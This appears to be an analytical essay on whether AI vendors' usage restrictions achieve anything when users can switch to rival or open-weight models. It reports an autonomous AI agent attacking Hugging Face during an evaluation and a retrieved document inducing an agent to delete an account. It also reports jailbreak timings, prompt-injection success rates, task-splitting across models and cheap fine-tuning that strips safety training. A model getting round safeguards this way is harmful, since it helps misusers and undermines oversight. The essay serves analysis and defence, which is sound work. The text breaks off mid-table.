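# Whether restrictions on AI models work when users can switch vendors

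## What vendors restrict, and why switching may undo it

Companies that sell access to AI models limit what customers may do with them. They publish rules, write conditions into contracts, filter requests and answers, close accounts, and refuse to serve some countries and customers. These limits depend on the vendor controlling the computers that run the model, which users reach over the internet through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). A user whom one vendor refuses may find the same ability in a rival company's model or in an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control. Critics conclude that the restrictions achieve little, while supporters reply that the alternative is often weaker, slower or harder to reach.

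In July 2026, vendors' guardrails blocked Hugging Face, a company that hosts a public library of AI models and datasets, from using leading commercial models to investigate an attack on its own systems. An autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack and left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security staff sent this material to the commercial models first, but it was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff could have reworded the requests, asked a vendor for special clearance or tried more vendors. Instead, they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

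Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intrusion had come from its own model evaluation. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies one of the two models responsible as GPT-5.6 Sol and notes that the defenders' open-weight model was Chinese. Hugging Face's staff were blocked on every hosted model they tried, but they did the work with the open-weight model instead. This is only one case, and the user was a legitimate company unusually well equipped to run a large model itself. Hugging Face also says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

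### Two layers of control

A vendor can use value training to shape what a model is disposed to do, or it can limit the model from outside with application-layer restrictions, such as policies, contract terms, filters and account checks. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI has a counterpart called the Model Spec. According to Lawfare, such a document can guide the writing of artificial training examples, enter the model's reasoning, or serve as the standard for grading its answers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind draw much the same distinction between model-level and system-level mitigations, and they want both so that one catches what the other misses.

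A model trained to refuse harmful requests can judge a request only by the text it is given. Some requests are dual-use, meaning that the same answer can serve benign or harmful ends. OpenAI gives the example of a question about fireworks, which could come from someone planning a Fourth of July display or from someone building explosives. A model that has learned only to comply or refuse has to decide based on how harmful the wording looks.

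The problem is more serious when models act as agents, sending messages or deleting records for a user. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) say an action oversteps when it exercises any authority the user did not grant. Because the text doesn't contain the authority the user granted, they argue, no amount of training on text can teach a model to respect it. In their main example, a retrieved document asks an agent to delete a user account as part of "QA testing". The original model refused, while a version with extra training against such attacks carried out the instruction in 78% of cases. This is good evidence that a particular kind of defence training can backfire. It is weaker evidence that a model cannot make these judgements itself, because the original model refused with only the text to go on.

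The outer layer includes the usage policy, the vendor's published rules on what customers may do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has been in force since 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It applies to everyone who submits inputs, including through cloud providers, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make it part of the user's contract. Among other things, it prohibits designing weapons, writing malware and tracking people without their consent. It also requires a qualified person to review advice on matters such as medical treatment or credit. Other components enforce the policy, and they differ in the information they can use.

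| Control | Information it works from | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Value training | The text the model receives | Produce a refusal or a partial answer; stays in the weights until someone trains it out |
| Usage policy and contract | None of its own; depends on detection by other means | Give the vendor grounds to end service; binds only those who agreed to it |
| Safeguard classifier (a separate program that screens requests or answers) | The content of an exchange | Block an answer as it happens |
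| Monitoring and bans | An account's activity over time, and tips from outside | Warn, slow, suspend or close the account |
| Country and identity checks | Location, payment details, documents | Turn a user away before any request |
| Trusted access (a scheme that gives verified users abilities withheld from the public) | Evidence of who the user is and what the work is for | Lift particular blocks for that user |

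Classifiers are fast but imprecise. Under the policy, a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and people in security and the life sciences can apply for verification and looser safeguards. Monitoring is slower but draws on more information. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how staff notice suspicious activity, investigate it, identify who is responsible where they can, ban the accounts, and share what they learned with governments and other companies.

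Country checks, identity checks and trusted access are all deployment gates, which determine who can use a model, or what they can use it for, before it answers anything. A negotiated contract is also a deployment gate. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved them.

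### The proposal to separate the layers

If a model cannot identify its users, the developer could train it in general values, such as honesty and an unwillingness to help with plain harm, and use a deployment gate to control which users get which abilities. It is not clear who first proposed this. An early forum post, *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models*, suggested giving refusals their own signal so that a developer could bypass them for trusted users doing defensive work. It also warned that this would make it easier for anyone with unfiltered access to the model to switch refusals off.

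Later proposals are more elaborate. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) suggests sorting outputs into risk categories and releasing each one only to users whose verified credentials match its category, but it doesn't settle how to verify users. *Palette* (2026) proposes a small set of added parameters for each professional field, which a provider merges into the model to relax its safety rules for an authorised group. These additions are easy to remove and document, but they can also relax the rules in related cases they weren't trained on.

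Anthropic has tested a training method called GRAM that gathers dual-use knowledge, such as virology, into a module. The developer can then delete the module or keep it for trusted deployments. With four categories, each kept or deleted, a single training run yields 16 versions of the model.

*Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) describes this arrangement algebraically. The weights stay fixed, and the provider has a finite set of control points, each with an ordered scale of privilege. One configuration ranks above another only if it is at least as high at every point, and moving up can only enlarge what the model may compute. When several parties with different authority share the model, the paper evaluates usefulness at the meet of their configurations (the lowest setting at each point), where the model can do least, and security at the join (the highest setting at each point), where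 it can do most.

The phrase "general values" is the weak spot here, because a model's values affect what customers can use it for. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* gives the example of a general who, in preparation for a coup, tells an AI system to make a new regiment loyal to him alone. A model trained to follow instructions within fixed prohibitions complies, while one trained to be a good citizen refuses and reports him. The second model restricts its customer more severely than most contracts would, even though no usage policy is involved.

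Breunig (2026), in *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment*, reaches a similar view from the buyer's side, arguing that a military purchaser should worry less about the terms of service than about the judgement already built into the model. Widening or narrowing access to such a model cannot make it neutral. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, instead question who should set the limits. They argue that if the public finds a military use of AI unacceptable, it should pass laws against that use rather than count on a company to act in the public interest.

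### The replacement objection

A restriction may work as designed and still change nothing, because the user goes elsewhere. Whatever the user turns to is a substitute, and displacement is the part of the blocked use that reappears through substitutes. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that withholding a model delays only those who lack another route to a comparable ability. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal a model, copy it, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. A small team of defenders often cannot do any of these, so restriction may slow the defenders more. Commey states the argument mathematically but does not recommend open release, since restrictions may still hold back opportunists.

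Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that displacement can make matters worse, because when vendors or governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, demand moves to informal channels and offshore providers, where nobody can audit it. Part of the evidence is a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had proof that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that workplace bans don't stop all use, but it doesn't measure how much use they prevent. Ignoring an office rule is also far easier than getting around being cut off by a vendor.

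The objection holds only if users have an adequate substitute, and what counts as adequate depends on the task. Commey notes that a model may be good enough to find software flaws but not to run an intrusion by itself. The capability gap is the difference between the restricted model and the best available substitute, measured in performance or in months of progress. Switching also takes work. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes businesses that would have to rebuild and re-evaluate core parts of a product and retrain their staff, which may deter even well-resourced organisations.

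People usually aim the objection at policies and filters, but it also applies to value training, because users turn to a substitute whether the refusal comes from the model's trained dispositions or from a classifier. Replacement alone is therefore no reason to move restrictions from filters to training, or the reverse. The two do differ when weights are open, since a downloaded copy keeps its trained dispositions but not the vendor's filters and account checks. That advantage of training may not last, because Gomes cites an experiment in which further training on as few as ten hostile examples, costing under $0.20, compromised a model's safety training.

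### Four ways round a restriction

A user can evade the restriction on the same platform, for example by jailbreaking (wording a request so that the safeguards miss it), opening a new account after a ban, hiding their location, or buying from a reseller (an intermediary that sells access without the vendor's authorisation, often through false or stolen accounts). The user still gets the restricted model, and the vendor may still notice.

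When a user switches vendors, the first vendor can no longer monitor them, and the new vendor's rules apply, which may be looser or may block the same thing. If the user runs an open-weight model themselves, no outside party supervises them, but they may lose performance and have to pay for hardware.

The last route is to copy the restricted model, either by stealing its weights or by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs until it reproduces the original's abilities. Distillation can transfer those abilities without the safeguards, which is one reason OpenAI gives for banning it.

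Anthropic explicitly prohibits jailbreaking, ban evasion, unauthorised resale and distillation. No usage policy can prohibit a refused customer from going to a competitor or downloading a free model, and the replacement objection rests mainly on those two routes. Users also combine evasion with switching. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform for life-science researchers that disguised its traffic to reach Claude from unsupported regions, and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

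### Who is being refused

Some misusers have more of these routes open to them than others. A casual misuser has a passing motive and little patience, and may give up at the first refusal. An organised criminal can buy stolen accounts and resold access as an ordinary business expense. A state body can also turn to theft, large-scale copying or a model of its own. Technical skill is becoming a poor way to tell these groups apart. In the cases Anthropic reports, a lone activist with stolen keys, profit-seeking individuals and a state espionage operator all sustained campaigns against many victims. The groups still differ in how much they want the result and which substitutes they can reach.

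A customer with bargaining power can openly ask the vendor to change its terms, and switch to another vendor if it declines. In February 2026, the Pentagon, which had signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful purposes" (Internet Governance Project, *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon*, 2026). This kind of term, called an "any lawful use" clause, lets the customer use the model for anything legal, even if the vendor's policy forbids it.

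### Two measures of effectiveness

A restriction's effect can be measured by how much of a use the vendor stops on its own platform or by how much that use falls overall. If a vendor blocks *N* attempts and a share *d* of them reappears through substitutes, overall use falls by *N*(1 − *d*). For example, if 70 of 100 blocked attempts move to substitutes, the vendor has stopped 100 attempts on its platform, but overall use has fallen by 30.

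Counting attempts gives a poor substitute the same weight as the original. A better measure weights each attempt by uplift, which is how much more a user achieves with a model than without it. If the restricted model would have given uplift *u* and the substitute gives *s*, total uplift falls by *N*(*u* − *ds*). When the substitute is half as useful, the same invented numbers give a reduction of 65 units out of a possible 100, although 70 of the 100 users continued with the substitute. The formula leaves out people who never tried because they expected a refusal, and the legitimate work that a restriction blocks.

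Vendors can count what happens on their own platforms. Anthropic reports on 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Estimating *d* would require knowing what the people behind those accounts did next, much of it on systems that Anthropic cannot observe.

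## What theory predicts when users can change vendors

When a vendor blocks a use, users' decisions determine how much of it moves to other vendors. The examples use simple arithmetic with invented figures to show what those decisions depend on.

### One user's choice

A user with a task to do can choose among several sources of help, such as the restricted model, a rival's model, an open-weight model or resold access. Each source has a capability *c*, which is what its help would be worth for this task if it answered everything. It blocks a share *b* of the user's requests, and it costs *k* to reach, counting money, time, risk and the work of moving. Its value to the user is

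*v* = *c*(1 − *b*) − *k*

and the user picks the source with the highest *v*. The effect of a restriction on this user is the fall in the best available value.

Suppose a model is worth 100 to a user who already has an account, so it costs nothing extra to reach. The vendor then blocks 90% of the user's requests, which reduces the model's worth to 10. A substitute that blocks nothing is worth 85 and costs 5 to reach, so its net value is 80. The user switches and loses 20, instead of the 90 they would have lost without a substitute.

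If a user values a vendor's unrestricted model at 100 and the next best option at 80, and the model loses value in proportion to the share of requests it blocks, the user would leave at any block rate above 20%. The restricted model would then be worth less than 80. Raising the rate from 30% to 99% would leave this user no worse off, though it may drive away legitimate customers. The most value that one vendor's restrictions can take from a user is the difference in value between its unrestricted model and the user's next best option.

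The result changes if the second vendor also blocks 90% of requests:

| Who blocks 90% of requests | Value of first model | Value of substitute | Best available | User's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| First vendor only | 10 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Second vendor only | 100 | 3.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 3.5 | 10 | 90 |

The user loses 20 if only the first vendor adopts its restriction, nothing if only the second does, and 90 if both do. So evidence that one vendor's restriction achieved little while its rivals had none doesn't show that it would achieve little if the rivals adopted it too. An open-weight model worth 60 that cost 10 to run would limit the loss from both restrictions to 50, whatever the two vendors agreed.

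The burden of switching matters most to users who care least about the result. Suppose a casual user would get 4 from the model without the filter and 3.4 from the substitute. Switching still subtracts 5, which is more than the substitute is worth, so this user stays with the restricted model and gets 0.4. The filter has removed 90% of the value for the casual user, compared with 20% for the determined user.

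Buyers face switching costs in other trades too. Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) questions the assumption that countries cut off from American weapons quickly find other suppliers, because a buyer's decision to switch depends on several factors. Changing AI vendors is usually easier than changing fighter aircraft suppliers, so *k* is probably smaller for AI.

The formula also assumes the user chooses one source, but a careful user can combine two. If they use the restricted model for the 10% of requests it still answers and the substitute for the rest, they get 10 + 76.5 − 5 = 81.5, slightly better than switching completely. Someone who needs only one answer can also keep rewording the request. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing, 20 attempts would succeed about 88% of the time. The filter would then do little unless the vendor noticed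 the failed attempts and closed the account.

### Thresholds and delay

The average loss is a poor guide to harms that require a minimum level of capability. If a harm needs a capability of 95 and the substitute has only 85, the restriction prevents it, except when requests get past the filter. If the harm needs only 70, it still happens, and the restriction's only effect is the 5 that the user loses by switching. Commey's distinction between finding software flaws and running a whole intrusion is an example, because one restriction can prevent the second without preventing the first.

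Requests that get past the screening matter more for some harms than for others. With a 90% block rate, someone who needs a single answer to cause harm will get it one time in ten, while someone who needs five separately screened answers will get them all once in 100,000 times if the screenings are independent. They probably aren't, since a disguise that has worked once is likely to work again.

When substitutes are improving, a restriction delays harm rather than preventing it. If a substitute now at 85 gains 2.5 points a month, it will reach the restricted model's present level of 100 in six months, so the capability gap is six months. But the harm that requires a level of 95 will become possible in four months. Even if the vendor has a much better model by then, the delay is still four months, because the harm requires only 95.

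The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose the restricted model can find 1,000 exploitable flaws in widely used software, and substitutes can find the same flaws six months later. Defenders can fix 100 a month once they have the model. One flaw open to attackers for one month counts as one flaw-month of exposure.

- If the vendor gives everyone the model at once, attackers start with 1,000 flaws and defenders take ten months to close them, for a total of about 5,000 flaw-months.
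- If only defenders have it for the first six months, 400 flaws remain when the substitutes arrive and defenders close them in four more months, for a total of about 800.
- If the vendor withholds it from defenders as well, the total is 5,000 again, starting six months later.

In this example, a head start for defenders cuts exposure by 84%, while a restriction that treats attackers and defenders alike only delays that exposure. If defenders could fix only ten flaws a month, the same head start would cut exposure by about 12%. The case for pairing a restriction with trusted access is therefore strongest when defenders can finish most of their work within the capability gap.

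For some uses, defenders have nothing to fix during a delay. If a government wants to use a model to sort through its citizens' messages, a six-month delay helps those citizens only if a court or legislature acts in that time.

### Many vendors deciding separately

The number of vendors matters because a user needs only one of them to agree. If each vendor refuses a particular use with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the probability that all five vendors in a market refuse is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. With ten vendors, it falls to 0.11. For ten vendors to block a use 90% of the time, each would have to refuse it about 99% of the time.

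Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse a general problem of this form. Each of *N* agents can undertake an initiative whose true value to everyone is *V*\*. No agent knows *V*\*. Each one sees it with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate comes out positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, an agent correctly holds back from a harmful initiative with probability *F*(−*V*\*), so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

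*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*

The vendors' 0.8 is one possible value of *F*(−*V*\*). When *V*\* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, each agent holds back about 84% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one goes ahead is about one half. This happens even though every agent in the model wants the common good and the errors are unbiased, because the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome. The average estimate would usually have been right.

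The model fits vendors imperfectly. Vendors earn money by agreeing to supply a customer, so they are more likely to agree wrongly than they would be through honest error alone. The model also assumes that the initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, but one vendor may supply a customer under closer supervision than another would.

Having many vendors also corrects mistaken refusals. When an initiative is beneficial, a few overcautious agents do no damage, because somebody else will probably go ahead. At Hugging Face, for example, staff used an open-weight model for defensive work that hosted models had refused. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a broader case, citing a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues offer two possible explanations: people may remember the successes of lone dissenters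 better than the failures, and other pressures may have held back independent action too strongly in the past. For AI restrictions, the value of an extra willing vendor probably depends on the use. It helps if most refusals are mistakes, but is dangerous if granting one harmful request could do great damage.

An agent who understands the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by requiring a higher estimate before acting. Assuming that true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four, compared with zero for a lone agent. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise objects to treating the curse as a flaw inherent in agents. A vendor that is the only one willing to serve a customer could take that as evidence that it has misjudged the case. But this correction works only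 for vendors that are trying to judge correctly, because a vendor that mainly wants the contract will treat the other vendors' refusals as an opportunity.

Shared norms work because vendors no longer decide independently. If all ten vendors follow one common rule, and that rule forbids the use with probability 0.8, then all ten refuse with probability 0.8 instead of 0.11. If the common rule covers half of all cases and vendors decide the rest separately, the probability that all ten refuse is about 0.45. However, if a common rule wrongly permits or forbids a use, every vendor makes the same mistake.

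Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways of agreeing on a rule, including deferring to existing laws or customs and holding a majority vote among those able to act. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February. Laws can make refusal more likely as well as more uniform, because they penalize vendors that allow a forbidden use. But national laws can differ, and the most permissive country then determines whether the use is available. If ten vendors answered to three governments, and each government independently forbade a use with probability 0.8, the chance of a complete ban would still be only 0.51, compared with 0.11 if each vendor independently refused with the same probability.

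Restrictions are less effective when users can switch to a model with open weights. A hosted vendor can later decide to stop serving a customer, but a developer cannot recall copies of weights it has already released.

### What refusing costs the vendor

A vendor that refuses a contract always loses the revenue, but it reduces the harm only if no other vendor takes the contract. As replacement becomes more certain, the benefit of refusing shrinks towards zero while the lost revenue stays the same. If each vendor reasons this way, their combined decisions can make replacement certain.

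How bad this is depends on how much vendors care about the harm. Suppose two vendors compete for a contract worth 10, which they split if both are willing to supply the customer. Each also counts the harm as a loss to itself, no matter which vendor supplies the customer.

| How each vendor counts the harm | Both refuse | One supplies alone | Both supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a loss of 15 | 0 each | Supplier −5, refuser −15 | −10 each |
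| As a loss of 6 | 0 each | Supplier 4, refuser −6 | −1 each |

When the harm counts for 15, a vendor does best by refusing if it expects the other to refuse, and by supplying if it expects the other to supply. Both will refuse if they trust each other, and a believable public commitment might be enough to create that trust. When the harm counts for 6, each vendor does better by supplying, regardless of what the other does, so both supply and end up worse off than if both had refused. Pledges won't hold then, and the vendors need penalties that change the payoffs.

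Refusal can also weaken a vendor's later restrictions if the lost contract helps a rival pay for a model that closes the capability gap. But the vendor may gain staff or customers who approve of the refusal, which would make its net loss smaller than the value of the contract.

A replacement vendor may not restore everything that the refusal removed. Christensen points out in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that an additional arms seller can lower prices and so let a regime buy more weapons. By the same reasoning, a vendor that withdraws can leave the customer paying higher prices and buying less. Todd (2012) argues in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that comparing a worker with one hypothetical replacement is too simple, because a chain of replacements follows. Something similar may happen among AI vendors with a limited supply of chips, since a rival that takes on the refused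 customer could have less capacity for its other customers.

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had helped popularise replaceability, later warned in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) that anyone who concludes from it that an action has little impact needs a much more detailed analysis. The warning also applies to vendors, because anyone who says a rival will take the contract is forecasting the rival's willingness, the quality of its model and the price, and could be wrong about each.

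### Whether it matters which layer refuses

The user-choice formula uses the total share of requests blocked, however they are blocked. Suppose a model's training leads it to refuse 60% of a user's requests, and a safeguard classifier stops three-quarters of the rest. Together they block 90%, and the user leaves for the substitute worth 80. The user would also leave if either training or the classifier blocked 90% by itself. The replacement objection therefore applies to a vendor that restricts its model when others don't, whether or not it splits the blocking between training and a classifier.

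The layers do differ in how easily a vendor can make exceptions. A vendor can lift a deployment gate for one customer without changing the model for anyone else. In the worked example, a verified customer whose block rate falls from 90% to zero gets the full 100 again and has no reason to switch. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, such exceptions helped Anthropic become a preferred supplier to the Pentagon, which used Claude for functions that the company's usage policy otherwise forbids. Exceptions to trained values usually take more work, because the developer has to train another version or build the choice into the model in advance. Anthropic builds in some choices through Claude's constitution, which instructs the model to accommodate operators (the businesses that build on it) when they change certain default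 behaviours. Modular methods such as GRAM and Palette would further narrow the difference between the layers.

Trained values also affect uses that no policy mentions. A contract term against autonomous weapons doesn't affect how a model summarises a supply report, but the training that shaped the model's judgement may. Breunig bases the embedded-judgement argument on this point. He argues that buyers use models to inform and make decisions, that developers deliberately design the models' outlook, and that there are far too many possible inputs to test. Breunig agrees with Anthropic's limits on use and suspects that its dispute with the Pentagon really was about permitted uses. But he expects many militaries to insist on auditing and influencing the later stages of training for the versions they buy. Anthropic already has some specialised models that don't fully fit its constitution.

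Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made a more hostile version of the argument. In Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), he describes the constitution as a corporate plan to impose Anthropic's own laws on Americans. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports his claim that the preferences trained into Claude could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour. Fortune (2026) also reports a related worry that a rogue developer might "poison the model" to make it useless to the military.

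These complaints mix two risks. One is sabotage, which the developer of any model could attempt, with or without a published constitution. The other is that a model might do slightly worse work on tasks its training disfavours without openly refusing. That would reduce *c* in the formula, whereas a refusal raises *b*, and it would be harder for the buyer to notice. Michael's reported remarks include no example of Claude doing this, and Fortune notes that the military was still using Claude to help identify targets in the war on Iran after the government ordered a phase-out.

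The possibility of embedded judgement still gives a cautious buyer a reason to look elsewhere, even if the vendor offers to remove every contractual limit. However, the next model will have its own embedded judgement. Breunig dismisses any vendor that claims its model is neutral, and predicts that the market will support several developers because each buyer wants one that it trusts. A user refused by one vendor would then also have more vendors to try.

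A user who downloads open weights can escape both layers, because the copy comes without the vendor's filters and the user can train away its refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe how much access different attacks require. Anyone who can send a model prompts can attempt a jailbreak. Retraining a hosted model requires at least a fine-tuning service from the vendor, and editing its internal representations requires access that normally only the developer has. Anyone who obtains the weights, through a public release or theft, can do all three.

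Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also identify a drawback of putting all restrictions in the outer layer. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more likely to hand over dangerous information, and training it to be harmless counteracts this. Their main subject is hypothetical future AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything, but they think the same trade-off may exist in a milder form today. If a developer dropped the harmlessness training and relied on gates, the model would readily help anyone who got past them. A skilled attacker with the weights could undo that training anyway, so it mainly protects against people who evade a hosted model's filters and don't know how to retrain the model.

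### Refusing when someone else will agree

A vendor may accept that a rival will replace it and still think that it ought to refuse. Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover 2003) examines this position. In one example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. He agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover notes that a hired killer could use the same defence, but he finds it hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences.

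A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone acted this way. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks the question doesn't help, because a full description of the scientist's act has to include that an equally qualified person would accept the job if he refused. If everyone in that exact position accepted, the result would be the same as if this one scientist did.

Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who declines the job can do something more useful, and a refusal on principle may slightly improve the moral climate of science. He can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects reinforce themselves, which Glover calls spirals. When a small party loses votes, for example, people think it has less chance of winning and even fewer vote for it. Glover admits that side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing.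 An obscure scientist with a large family to support and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job, whereas people would notice if someone as famous as Bertrand Russell refused.

A leading AI company is closer to Russell's position than to the obscure scientist's. Its refusal is public, and competitors, employees and legislators may respond to it. In the two-vendor example, if the second vendor cares about the harm, a visible refusal could persuade it that it won't be refusing alone. A small firm reselling access to someone else's model has little such influence, so it would need other reasons to refuse.

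Glover rejects one such reason, the wish to keep one's hands clean. He calls it the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that other people usually suffer for it. The principle also assumes that causing a harm is worse than knowingly allowing it, which he doubts. We may admire someone who acts on the principle and still think they chose wrongly.

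The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Glover is answering here, thought this leaves out integrity, the connection between a person's actions and deepest commitments. Two of his cases have become standard. In one, George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job making them. If he declines, a more zealous candidate will take it. In the other, soldiers are about to kill twenty captives, and Jim, a traveller, can save nineteen by shooting one himself.

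In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) uses Williams's cases of Jim and George to defend replaceability, the view that a worker's impact is the difference between what they do and what their replacement would have done. He notes that Williams thought Jim should probably shoot. He grants Williams's view of George, but argues that many people in controversial jobs have no commitment that the job would violate. His main historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill doesn't extend the defence to jobs such as contract killing.

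A vendor could use the same reasoning to justify accepting a contract, by arguing that it will keep some limits in place while its rival would keep none. This argument is stronger when the likely replacement is worse. But Schindler ran his factories badly and spent the proceeds on rescue. A vendor makes no comparable difference if it supplies the same service as its rival, keeps the profit and drops its limits when the customer objects.

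Replaceability is also easy to confuse with the claim that one contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal a villager's lunch of 100 beans. On their next raid, each takes one bean from every plate, so no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers still lose their lunch. He concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, reaches a similar conclusion about 1,000 people who each increase a victim's discomfort by turning up a machine one step, too little for the victim to notice. Some AI misuse adds up this way. If scammers use every vendor they can reach, each vendor's output adds to the total, and a vendor isn't excused by the fact that others supply the scammers too. The replacement argument applies only where one supplier takes another's place and the amount of harm stays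 the same.

Christensen argues that even then, a sale can add to the harm. British officials approved exports of tear gas that the Hong Kong police used on protesters in 2014, and the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, responded that the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen accepts that one supplier's gas can substitute for another's. But a sale can also cause what Christensen calls expressed harm, which comes from what the act of selling conveys, and these harms add up across sellers instead of replacing one another. This gives a vendor a reason to refuse even when other vendors would fully replace its sales, although that reason will matter little to anyone who cares only about how often the harmful use takes place.

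Christensen also separates what turns out to be true from what the seller had reason to believe. If the evidence before a sale suggested that no one else would supply the same weapons at the same price, the seller had strong reason to refuse, even if another supplier later turned up. An official who never looked at the evidence acts badly too, even if the sale makes no difference. By the same standard, an AI vendor that says its customers can go elsewhere would have to check what the substitutes can do before it agrees.

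## Tests of safeguards and of the models users could switch to

Forecasting what users will do after a model refuses them requires estimating how much a safeguard blocks and how good the best substitute is. Government institutes and researchers have tested both. The substitute tests are easier to apply to switching, because most safeguard tests measure how long experts take to get past the safeguard rather than how many ordinary users a vendor stops.

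### How long safeguards hold against experts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs red teams, groups of specialists who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. They measure how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, adds that the two models came out six months apart and that the improvement applies only to certain kinds of malicious request. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

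Testers were still able to bypass safeguards in 2026. In February, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that an AISI red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That is close to the times from 2025, so defences may have improved only as fast as attacks, though one result can't establish a trend.

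Jailbreaking times also differ between vendors. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of an AISI red team says that some vendors' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Vendors have concentrated on preventing particular kinds of misuse, and jailbreaking a model for other kinds can take only about ten minutes. Since a user needs only one vendor's model, a safeguard that takes five hours to break protects very little if a model that takes 30 minutes to jailbreak is good enough for the task.

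The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compiles developers' own figures on prompt injection, which it defines as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. Success rates fell slightly for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would have had about a 7% chance of success.

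None of these figures measures the share of real users' requests that a vendor blocks. Red-team members are skilled people whose job is to keep trying, so a safeguard that lasts six hours against them could still stop nearly all casual misuse. But once an expert has found a universal jailbreak, other people can use it without repeating the work, at least until the vendor notices and fixes the weakness.

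### Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking parts

Some users may not need a jailbreak, because they can divide a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. In 2024, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt studied how someone could do this by combining models that each seem safe when tested alone. A capable model with safeguards answers the innocent-looking requests, and a weaker model without safeguards puts the answers together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that leading models didn't refuse the earlier study's example tasks even when asked directly, so the study couldn't show how much splitting a task helps someone get past a refusal.

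Brown and colleagues designed a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, to measure this. They argue that most existing safety benchmarks are too easy, because an internet search or an open-weight model without safeguards can supply the answers. A useful question must be one that weak models can't answer, strong models can, and safety-trained models refuse. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects to make them more harmful, which produced 4,800 candidates. Several strong models agreed on the answers to 4,042 of these, and Claude refused 1,227 of those. Among the refused questions, the weak models failed only 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions in at least four of five runs.

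The main experiment used the 50 biology questions and allowed the attacker 12 calls to the strong model per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The second column has the best result from four types of jailbreak, and the third has the better result from two ways of splitting the task.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split task |
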